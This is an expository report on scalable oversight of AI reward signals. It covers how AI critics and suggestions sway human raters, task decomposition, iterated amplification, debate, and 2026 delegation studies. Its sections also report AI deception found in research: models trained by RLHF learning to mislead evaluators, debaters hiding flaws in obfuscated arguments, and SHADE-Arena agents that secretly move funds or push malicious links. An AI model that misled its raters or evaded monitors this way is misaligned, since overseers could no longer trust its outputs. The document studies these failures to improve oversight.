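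The critique studies suggest that raters are better at removing bad advice than at noticing what it leaves out. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, most of the model's critiques were about content missing from the summary, and raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. With this help, their average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may well be fairer, but the model helped determine which flaws the raters took into account.

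Developers also have to decide how many flaws the assistant should report. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more problems. It then caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, and they did not know which balance would give the best training labels. They warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which could make RLHF worse if they are consistent.

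Persuasive wording can also get an assistant's quirk past the human judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

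An assistant trained on raters' approval of its advice would face a similar pressure to be convincing. CriticGPT's training reduced this risk by having contractors insert bugs into code and record them, so they knew what a good critique should mention. This works for flaws that everyone would agree on, but it is much harder to insert a known mistake when quality is a matter of taste.

### When annotators see a model's suggestions

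Advice can also influence people without any argument, through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how anchoring affects subjective labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main test, annotators read excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York and chose the themes that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five annotators labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

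Without suggestions, these majority labels included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed. When other annotators saw GPT-4's proposals, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase. The theme "basing decisions on data" was assigned to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them, which could change a reader's conclusions about why people got vaccinated. Annotators were no faster with suggestions, but most groups felt more confident. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention.

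The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unaided annotators' labels and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. A developer who checks an AI judge against raters who have seen its suggestions would therefore overestimate how well it matches people.

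AI suggestions can influence experts too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy experts to assign topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. When the experts worked unaided, they agreed with 44% of GPT-4's labels on average, and GPT-4 found 58% of theirs. When they saw its suggestions first, the figures rose to 71% and 80%, and they worked more than twice as fast. Four experts are too few for precise estimates, but the shift appeared in all four documents.

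In an earlier stage of the same study, two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list in front of them. They mostly merged or removed its topics and seldom added new ones. GPT-4's list lacked five topics that the full group of experts put on the final list, including policing and surveillance, and civil society advocacy.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), however, student annotators corrected many of the suggestions they received, and the researchers concluded that the students seemed less likely to accept the model's errors. But an annotator can reject many suggestions and still accept others that she would not have chosen herself. To see how much suggestions influence labels, researchers need to compare assisted annotators' labels with those of unaided annotators.

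### Learning or capture?

A rater who moves towards the assistant's view may have learned something. The assistant might have pointed out that the discount rate on page 47 is wrong, and she would stand by her new verdict after checking the calculation herself. Or the assistant may have captured her judgement, which means she moved because of how it selected, ordered or worded its advice. With more time and full information, she would reject the new verdict. In Lang and Forré's model, capture can work through her beliefs, as with the one-sided list of citations. It can also change her values, for example if constant reminders about citations lead her to give them more weight than she would on reflection.

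For factual questions, an answer key can show whether the assistant's advice corrected a rater or misled her. Jain and colleagues had such a key because they knew which sentences were accurate. Without it, they would have seen only increased agreement with the assistant in both cases. They expect such keys to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and say there may already be no good way to get them for moral questions.

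The shift in Schroeder and colleagues' study is therefore hard to interpret. The annotators may have missed relevant themes that GPT-4 then pointed out. But the researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have interpreted some themes differently from the annotators. For "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 score was 0.20 against unaided labels and 0.76 against assisted ones. If GPT-4 interpreted the theme differently, its suggestions changed what the human labels measured.

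CriticGPT's review of ChatGPT training data raises the same problem. McAleese and colleagues ran it on responses that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a flaw, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Many of the extra flaws were probably real, but the critic's output determined which responses were reviewed again, and without an answer key we can't rule out that its wording also explains some of the difference.

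Developers can at least measure how much the advice changes each rater's verdict by asking for one verdict before showing the advice and another after. This comparison doesn't show whether the rater was right to change her verdict. Jain and colleagues cite research in which deciding before seeing advice reduced overreliance.

The distinction between learning and capture also assumes that the rater already has a preference. Lang and Forré treat the rater's values as fixed, but according to Ghafouri and colleagues, raters commonly lack a settled preference on the value judgements that matter most for alignment. In those cases, an assistant's suggestion can supply the missing preference.

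Many raters may give the same answer because they saw the same AI suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the interface highlighted those themes in advance. Suppose 100 raters have no opinion about technical appendices and split evenly when they work alone. If a suggestion leads 80 of them to choose the report with an appendix, the Bradley-Terry model gives the appendix a reward advantage of ln 4, or about 1.39. A developer who removes inconsistent raters to find genuine preferences would probably keep these labels, because the shared suggestion has made them consistent.

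## How is breaking a task into answerable questions supposed to help?

An assistant's advice can sway a rater because she has to judge more than she can check. Decomposition gives her less to judge. The developer splits the evaluation into subquestions that people can answer reliably, then turns the answers into a single score (recombination). Cotra suggests this partly for cases where the system knows more about a subject than its raters do. Since people supply every answer, the hope is that the reward reflects their preferences and that any assisting model only organises the work.

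### A flood-barrier report in six questions

Suppose the consultancy's rater has a day to compare the two flood-barrier reports and again misses the mistaken discount rate in report A. So the consultancy sends six questions to several people, each with only the relevant pages. An answer of 1 means yes, 0 means no, and anything in between means partly.

| Question | Points | Answer for A | Answer for B |
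|---|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Does the cost estimate include upkeep? | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the discount rate for future damage reasonable? | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it clear who would pay? | 15 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Does the report consider the poorer streets behind the harbour? | 15 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Would a council member know what to do next? | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each answer by its points and adding the results gives 65.5 for report A and 81.5 for report B. An economist can answer the third question by reading two or three pages, so report A now loses 25 points for the error that the general reader missed.

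In general, the reward for an output x is

r(x) = g(a₁, ..., aₖ)

where a₁ to aₖ are people's answers to k questions about x, and g is the rule that combines them. In the example, g is a weighted sum. People give the answers, but someone or something also has to choose the questions and g.

### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

The best-known version of this idea is iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone. A person works with several copies of a model that is still in training. Given a hard question, she writes a subquestion that would help, and a copy of the model answers it. She does this a fixed number of times, then uses the answers to answer the original question.

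A second model learns from records of these sessions to imitate how she picks subquestions and combines answers, which saves her time. This imitator and copies of the first model then work through many new questions together. The developers train the first model to give the resulting answers in one step, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model's subanswers are useless, so the person can answer only simple questions that don't need its help. The model learns to copy those answers. She can then use its subanswers to answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. The person and several copies of the model together do a little better than any single copy, so the model always has better answers to imitate. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. In an announcement for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei described this as a way for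 people to supervise indirectly.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One problem was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. The program splits 32 shuffles into 16 and another 16, and combining the answers is mechanical. As they acknowledge, these tests don't show whether people can split real tasks.

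They also sketch a realistic case in which a person compares two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Usefulness splits further into how well each design serves particular groups, how many passengers it can carry and how often it will break down. Cost splits into construction, maintenance and the balance between costs now and costs later. Judging that balance raises the question of how much people care about the future, which a discount rate partly expresses. Combining the answers, they write, "requires making value judgments", for example about which risks are acceptable.

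The research organisation Ought studied the same approach. Its *Factored Cognition* uses that name for any method that breaks reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes and a computer to work on a question, but she can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each and can do the same. With two levels of helpers, 10,101 people could spend about 2,500 hours on her question, although nobody spends more than 15 minutes. A tutorial by Ought contrasts systems trained only on their final results with systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise.

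Iterated amplification and Cotra's suggestion give people almost opposite roles. In iterated amplification, the model answers the subquestions, while a person chooses them and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues say that the goal of training is implicit in how the person does this. In Cotra's version, people answer the subquestions. If a developer uses this version and lets an assisting model choose the questions and g, the model takes over the work through which human values enter iterated amplification. People might then confirm that upkeep appears in the cost table, while the model decides how much upkeep matters.

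### Three conditions for success

A little algebra shows what has to go right. Suppose people's considered judgement of a report, h(x), is also a weighted sum. It covers n questions, which are all those that matter to them, with weights w₁ to wₙ. Let aᵢ* be the answer they would give to question i with enough time and information. The reward covers only k of these questions, with the answers aᵢ that people actually give and weights vᵢ. The difference between the reward and the considered judgement is then

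r − h = Σ vᵢ(aᵢ − aᵢ*) + Σ (vᵢ − wᵢ)aᵢ* − Σ wⱼaⱼ*

The first two sums run over the k questions asked, and the third runs over the questions left out.

The first sum is zero if people can answer each question correctly. The second is zero if g weighs the answers as people would. The third is zero if the questions cover everything that matters. A reward that meets all three conditions matches what people want.

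The sums can also cancel out or be the same for every report, and then they don't change which report scores higher. Leaving out a question about upkeep does no harm while every report covers upkeep equally well. But once training rewards other things, the policy can drop upkeep to make room for them. A list of questions that works well on today's reports can therefore fail on the reports that training produces.

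The conditions also conflict, because narrow factual questions are the easiest to answer correctly but leave more of the judgement to g. For example, anyone can confirm that a report names who would pay. It is harder to decide how to weigh that against a weak treatment of the poorer streets, and none of the six answers determines this.

### How the assistant's quirks return

Suppose an assisting model drafts the six questions and leaves out the discount rate, which gives the discount rate a weight of zero. Report A still scores 65.5, but report B falls to 56.5, so the worse report wins even though people answered every question correctly.

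The model can also change the weights by splitting a topic into more or fewer questions. Report A gains 4 points on report B from the question about sources. If the model favors citations, it might add separate questions about whether the sources are recent, varied and easy to find. If each question is worth 20 points and the answers are similar, five extra questions would put report A ahead. Each one would look reasonable to a person checking the list.

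The wording of a question can also change which report wins. Suppose the third question becomes "Does the report apply its 9% discount rate correctly?" The economist checks the arithmetic and truthfully answers yes for both reports. Report A now scores 90.5 and beats report B, because the question no longer covers whether 9% is a sensible rate. The model can also suggest an answer, which can sway people towards it, as in the experiment with conversations about Covid vaccination. Choosing which pages to show has a similar effect, since an economist who never sees the page with the rate can't object to it.

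Finally, the model can set the weights directly. In the original list, report B wins only if the discount rate question is worth more than 9 points. An economist might give it 50, while a model that weights all six questions roughly equally would give it about 17. B wins with either weight, but the model's choice of weights would decide a closer case.

As with a model-written rubric, a person can inspect and correct all of these choices but has difficulty noticing a missing question. The only extra protection over a rubric is that people answer the questions.

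### Who should do the splitting?

A person can write the questions once and use them for every report. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to split problems for language models, finds that this approach suits tasks with a well-understood process, such as designing, writing and testing software. A fixed list keeps the steps consistent, but it can't adapt to an individual case. The consultancy's six questions might work for most towns but fail to cover a town where the barrier would block a shipping channel.

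A model can adapt its questions to each case without being trained to split tasks. *RDA* (2026), a system that designs rewards for training other systems, prompts a model to split a task into stages that describe progress towards completion. The prompt asks for the fewest stages that describe the essential behaviour, with about five for simple tasks and about ten for complex ones. This is a sensible way to reward progress, but a wish about how to do the task, such as keeping the household robot away from the stool, doesn't naturally form a stage. It is left out unless the model includes it in another stage.

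In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose instead training a model to split tasks well. This planner, which may be more capable than any person, breaks a task into parts. A human-level AI, which developers keep updating as people's values change, solves and judges each part. The planner then combines the partial solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is the program's correctness score plus the sum of the human-level AI's scores for the parts.

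Breaking a task into answerable questions relies on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, the assumption that if the parts match human values, the whole will too. In their simple example of how this can fail, an AI agent has to book dinner at a restaurant that suits everyone in a group. It can ask one person for their preferred restaurants, find one that everyone likes, and book a table. Each of these parts is harmless, and combined in that order they do the job. But the agent could also book a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions and then look for one that suits the whole group. Each part is still harmless, but several restaurants would be holding tables for guests who won't come.

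Mai and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers could restrict how the planner combines parts, for instance by forbidding one loop inside another, which would rule out the unwanted bookings. They could keep the parts about as hard as a person can judge, because simpler parts leave more of the difficulty in how they are combined. The planner could also summarise its complete solution for the human-level AI to assess. A summary gives the assessor a view of the whole, but the planner chooses what goes into it, which brings back the problem of selective advice.

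The proposed reward adds up the scores for the parts, so if those scores are positive, it also favours plans with many easy parts over plans with a few demanding ones. Averaging the scores would remove that incentive, though the planner could still prefer parts that the judge tends to approve. The proposal also needs a program that can check the final result, and no such program exists for a flood-barrier report.

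There is no obvious target for training a model to ask the right questions. Christiano and colleagues point out that developers with an independent measure of quality could let an AI search for whatever method predicted it best, and no person would need to propose a way of splitting the task. Developers use decomposition because they lack such a measure, and the split then defines the goal. A model trained on people's approval of its questions could learn to write questions that only look thorough. How to divide this work between people and models remains unsettled, according to *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

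### Judgements that depend on the whole

Some faults don't belong to any one part. Suppose report A puts the barrier's benefits at £110 million and its costs at £100 million, and recommends building it. One reviewer finds that the true benefits are 5% lower, or £104.5 million. Another finds that the true costs are 5% higher, or £105 million. Either error alone would leave the benefits above the costs, so each reviewer correctly reports a small error that doesn't change the recommendation. Together the errors reverse it, because the true costs exceed the true benefits. A weighted sum can't capture this, since it subtracts the same amount for each error whether or not the other is present.

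One reply is to add a question about the combination. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a similar fix for debates in which every claim is correct but the overall impression is misleading. They add a question about which answer is better, given all the answers in that round. For the barrier, someone would see both corrections and say whether the recommendation still holds. This works when the relevant answers fit on a page, but less well for questions such as whether sixty pages form a coherent argument, because the person answering would need to read most of them.

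Christiano and colleagues instead reply that the split only produces training data, and the trained model can solve the problem as a whole, in a way that looks nothing like the split. The split doesn't need to be efficient either. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. They compare this to human organisations, which often achieve more than individuals despite office politics and conflicting aims, problems that copies of one model should mostly avoid. The copies can also work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel are less of an obstacle.

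The reply is more convincing about ability than about preferences. A model may well learn to reason about the whole report from scores for its parts, but the reward doesn't encourage coherence if no score depends on it. The comparison with organisations also has limits. Companies split work well where each part has a clear standard, as on a production line, but that doesn't show that every judgement can be split this way.

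*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* likewise notes that the parts of a split task may lose context or leave too much unspecified, and that nobody yet knows which tasks split usefully. An alternative for tasks that don't split is to divide the supervision among experts, as in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025). The paper uses complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer instead of the right one. A hydrologist who can't say which of five reports is best overall might still be able to rule one out.

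### Do small errors add up?

Whether errors accumulate depends on g. If the conclusion requires every answer to be right, and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, then six answers are all right about 74% of the time. If each of the six questions splits into six more, and each of those into another six, the chance that all 216 answers at the bottom are right is about 1 in 65,000. If g instead takes an average, random errors partly cancel out, but errors that all the answers share, such as those caused by an assistant's wording, do not.

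Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider this problem unsolved, concluding that existing methods can't properly recombine related answers. They write about AI agents doing safety research to judge how likely a new system is to be dangerous, but their argument applies to any judgement that combines uncertain evidence. Suppose three people each check one of the barrier report's forecasts, for rainfall, sea level and storm surges, and give it a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If the errors were independent, all three forecasts would be badly wrong only 0.8% of the time. If all three depend on the same climate model, and that model is the source of the risk, the figure is 20%. People can answer each subquestion perfectly and still reach a badly overconfident total, because g treats related answers as separate evidence.

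They also object that some subquestions will still require difficult judgements on which experts disagree. They think splitting a task can still help, as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Whether the safety research they have in mind meets this condition is an open question.

### Flaws hidden in long arguments

The most serious theoretical objection comes from work on a related method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and that a person then judge which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters were supposed to lead the judge to the weak point of a long argument, so she would need to examine only a small part of it. When Barnes and Christiano tried this with human debaters, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument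 with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and think it may also limit iterated amplification.

A debater can defend an answer that might be wrong by picking a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false claims to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, and the honest opponent doesn't know.

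Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large number known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore has none. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a debate judge. But in the physics questions they studied, dishonest arguments were hard to tell apart from honest ones, which can also be long and fail because of a single mistake.

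Suppose the case for the barrier has 1,000 steps, one of which is false and makes the whole case fail, and people check 20 steps at random. They have a 2% chance of finding the false one. An honest argument of the same length would pass all 20 checks, and the flawed one passes them 98% of the time, so people learn almost nothing from the checks. If the case failed only when at least 100 steps were false, 20 checks would find at least one false step in a failed case about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano say people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search, or if it fails only when it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

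The assisting model can say where the flaw is if it knows, but its reasons for a conclusion may look nothing like the steps that people can check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a computation that is short in a form an AI can judge can be impossibly long in a form a person can judge. For example, a model with experience of thousands of flood forecasts might correctly judge that a new one is wrong without being able to point to the faulty step.

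Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have responded with prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This means the honest side doesn't have to find the exact flaw. The method still assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates, an assumption that again favours robust arguments.

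### Answers out of context

Splitting also changes what people think about when they answer. A resident may say no when asked whether a four-metre wall along the harbour is acceptable, then say yes after reading that every cheaper option leaves 200 homes exposed. Her first answer is sincere, but she wouldn't want the reward to use it. Here aᵢ differs from aᵢ* because she didn't know what the wall was for, even though nobody gave her false information.

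Giving raters less context can also help. A rater who enjoys a report's prose may go easy on its costs, but an economist who sees only the cost table has no such reason to be lenient. Isolating a question may therefore make factual answers more accurate, but it can also remove the considerations that an answer about values should depend on.

Christiano and colleagues would let people look up small parts of a long document as they need them, for example to answer a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. This gives the resident access to the page about the 200 homes, but she has to know that she needs it. If an assisting model picks the pages for her, it also influences her answer.

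## What happened when decomposition was tried?

Decomposition works if people answer the subquestions correctly, the weights match their own, and the questions cover everything that matters. Researchers have been testing parts of this since about 2020. The early experiments split tasks in simple ways or didn't involve people. In two larger studies from 2026, a model split the tasks and people answered some of the subquestions.

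### Early attempts

Ought tried factored cognition with human participants in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid. These judgments exposed some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

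OpenAI researchers had more success with summaries of whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 summarise short passages, then summarise groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. Other people, who had read the books, then rated the final summaries from 1 to 7. About 5% of the summaries got a 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% got a 5. Many read like lists of events instead of coherent accounts. A theme that develops over a whole novel may look unimportant in each passage, and once a low-level summary drops a detail, later steps can't restore it.

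In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic had a model split a question into subquestions, answer each one separately, and combine the answers. The model's final answers depended more closely on its written reasoning than they did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, though they were somewhat less accurate. This matters for supervision because checking a written step is pointless if the answer rests on something else. No person answered the subquestions, so the study doesn't show whether people could have.

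### A model splits the task and people fill the gaps

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested people and a model on 1,886 questions with known answers, taken from nine existing test sets. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and over 420 lay participants recruited online answered them unaided. The researchers then picked the questions on which the model was least confident, about a tenth of most sets, and had 59 participants try them with a method called subtask delegation.

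In this method, GPT-5-mini splits the question into subquestions, answers each one and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The participant must answer any subquestion for which the model's confidence is below 0.8 and may correct the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combines the answers into a final one. The model therefore determines the subquestions, which of them participants must answer and how the answers count toward the result. On average, it produced almost nine subquestions and required the participant to answer fewer than two.

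The published percentages for the 122 test questions correspond to these numbers of correct answers, with people's answers decided by majority vote:

| Test set | Questions | People unaided | With delegation | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up online) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
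| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Three sets on detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Delegation raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions), but lowered it by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond. These figures are less precise than they look because the gains amount to so few questions. Overall, accuracy fell from 35.2% to 29.5%.

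FACTS Search is the most convincing success, since delegation beat both the people and the model. Many of its questions chain several facts together, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. One person can look up the year and then the election, and neither step requires seeing the whole question. People had to answer nearly half of the subquestions in this set.

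The larger gain on QuALITY probably has little to do with people's answers. GPT-5-mini passed only 0.5% of the subquestions to participants, and the final score was the same as the model's own. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting the questions focused attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that the model answered almost every subquestion and wrote the final answer, so its judgement replaced the participant's.

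On GPQA Diamond, the one question that delegation got right was a chemical synthesis that proceeds one reagent at a time. The others required people to consider several expert constraints together, such as a molecule's spectrum and its symmetry. For some of these questions, the model gave every subanswer a confidence of at least 0.9, sent no subquestions to people and still got the wrong answer. It had a similar problem with logic puzzles from BIG-Bench. It translated each character's statement into formal logic but never made solving the puzzle a subquestion, which left the hardest step until the subanswers were combined.

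### How the main question disappeared

The deception sets contain conversations with AI assistants and records of their work. Participants had to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one case from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents secretly pursue a harmful side task, an agent moved funds to an unauthorised account while doing ordinary office work. GPT-5-mini split this case into 14 subtasks about routine matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them with high confidence. None of the subtasks was to judge whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, and none went to a person.

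In another case, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In both cases, it split up the subject of the conversation instead of the question that people were supposed to answer.

Delegation produced wrong answers to all 17 deception questions. The paper's summary lists the effect as zero points, but the detailed results show accuracy falling from 57%, 17% and 100% on the three question sets to 0% on each. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the final answers must have been consistently biased toward the wrong option or failed to address the question.

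This severely violates the third condition, that the questions cover everything that matters. The participants' accuracy on the subquestions made no difference, because no correct answer about a spreadsheet column would have revealed the theft. They could see the original question, but the method gave them no way to answer it directly.

The model's confidence didn't help decide when to involve people either. On the deception sets, given a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the model was about equally likely to be more confident in either. Asking people only when the model is unsure therefore can't direct them to its mistakes. Only 2.3% of the subtasks in SHADE-Arena went to people. The same weakness appeared when Xu and colleagues assigned whole questions to either the model or people. People were right and the model wrong on 85 of 952 questions, but the best-performing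 rule gave people only nine of those.

The researchers also argue that delegation avoided overreliance. They compare it with another method, in which participants saw the model's two likeliest answers with brief explanations. This raised individual accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, 61% of the participants who saw its suggestions adopted one. Delegation showed no such pattern, which the researchers attribute to participants answering the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. However, they also say the interface displayed the model's answer and confidence for each subtask, and their explanation fails if participants saw those answers.

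### Keeping the objective in view

The obvious fix is to tell the model what the subquestions are for. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a later study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, did this in a revised form of delegation. The assisting model, Gemini 3 Flash, first states the overall objective and explains how each subtask serves it. It answers each subtask several times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. High-confidence answers appear as suggestions that the rater can edit, and the rater answers the remaining subtasks. The model then splits unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

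The study is much larger than the earlier one, with 3,957 questions from eight test sets and 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Three people answered each question unaided, three with delegation and three with the top-N method, which shows three likely answers with short reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote those answers, and raters saw them in random order, without the model's ranking or confidence.

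The collapse on deception did not recur. On SHADE-Arena, groups of three raters were right 71.7% of the time with delegation, compared with about 61% unaided. This fits the idea that keeping the objective in view helps meet the third condition, but it isn't a clean test, because this study used a different assisting model and included questions on which the model was confident. Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so the raters may just have come closer to its answers.

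Average accuracy across all eight sets was 62.5% unaided, 64.5% with delegation and 61.7% with top-N, but the effects varied widely between sets. Both methods added more than 30 points on a set, based on legislation and medical sources, about when a real difference between groups calls for treating people differently. Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS Search, where Sonnet had to write its suggestions without searching the web.

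### More agreement and fewer corrections

The small overall gain came with a large loss on the questions where people were most needed. Where Gemini was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.2% of the time, but groups using delegation were right only 21.8% of the time. Where Gemini was right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 points. From these and the other published figures, one can work out roughly what happened per 1,000 questions:

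| Outcome | People unaided | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and people both right | 492 | 565 |
| Only Gemini right | 142 | 69 |
| Only people right | 132 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 234 | 286 |

With delegation, people gave 73 more correct answers on questions Gemini had already got right and 52 fewer on questions it had got wrong. The 73 add nothing for a developer who already has Gemini's answers, while the 52 are lost chances to correct them. If the developer could always tell which of the two was right, people and Gemini together would get 766 questions right without delegation and about 714 with it.

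In reward specification, human labels can therefore become more accurate while containing more of the assisting model's errors. If those errors follow a pattern, a reward model trained on the labels will learn it.

Top-N had almost the same effect. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The method is supposed to give people alternatives, and sometimes the list included the right answer but Sonnet had ranked another answer first. In those cases, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on Liar's Bench, a test of whether an AI's message is deceptive. The raters couldn't see the ranking, so they probably found the same wrong answer plausible themselves or were convinced by Sonnet's reasons for it.

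With delegation, people mostly reviewed existing answers. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, and 86.5% of sessions contained no blank subtask. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when people answer every subquestion themselves.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned participants at random. Each method also used a different model, so the results can't separate the effect of delegation from the effect of using Gemini. Small differences are especially doubtful. Before the researchers corrected the problem, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers on CulturalBench because of their format, but only 0.08% of the answers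 given with delegation, which accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that test.

The loss of corrections is harder to dismiss because it is much larger than the two-point overall gain and appeared with both methods and both models. It is also consistent with the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which raters did worse on claims the assistant had misjudged after seeing its verdict and reasoning.

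Human answers are worth keeping because people make different mistakes from models. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincide, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two sources always fail on the same questions. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while a model and unaided people scored 0.41. On seven of the eight sets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall. Having a second model answer the subquestions instead would therefore save time but lose some of these corrections.

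Splitting a question can also create several different errors instead of spreading the assistant's own. One question from FACTS Search asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but delegation showed raters only its subquestions. Three raters started from three different facts that Gemini had filled in, and each reached a different wrong director. One of them saw the right name early on, at 60% confidence, but rejected it in the next round.

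### Splitting the work of an automatic grader

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study at the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model a better judge when it answers all of them itself. They compared five ways of getting a language model to grade open-ended answers, using five models and four sets of work with expert grades. The sets covered persuasive essays, long answers about biology techniques, an AI agent's work on biology tasks, and attempts to get harmful answers out of a model.

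One method gave the grader a single rubric, and another, criteria decomposition, broke the grading criteria into smaller parts. The researchers measured each method's error as the average distance between its grades and the experts', adjusted for the grading scale. The single rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods.

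This fits the earlier result from Gunjal and colleagues, whose grader did better with one overall score than with a weighted sum of separate criteria. Experts may be grading partly on how the parts of an answer fit together, which a grader that works through the parts separately can miss. Dev and colleagues found no consistent advantage from giving the grader an itemised list, though it may help with small models or tasks that have many separate criteria.

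The study weakens the assumption that more structure makes a judgement more accurate. A developer who splits a rubric so that people can inspect it may have to accept less accurate grades. But the study concerns models grading alone, so it isn't evidence against asking people narrower questions, which may help because a person, unlike a model, may be unable to hold sixty pages in mind at once.

### Who sets the weights?

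None of these studies tests the second condition directly, because a question with an answer key needs no trade-off between values. Other researchers have split preferences themselves into parts but have disagreed about who should recombine them.

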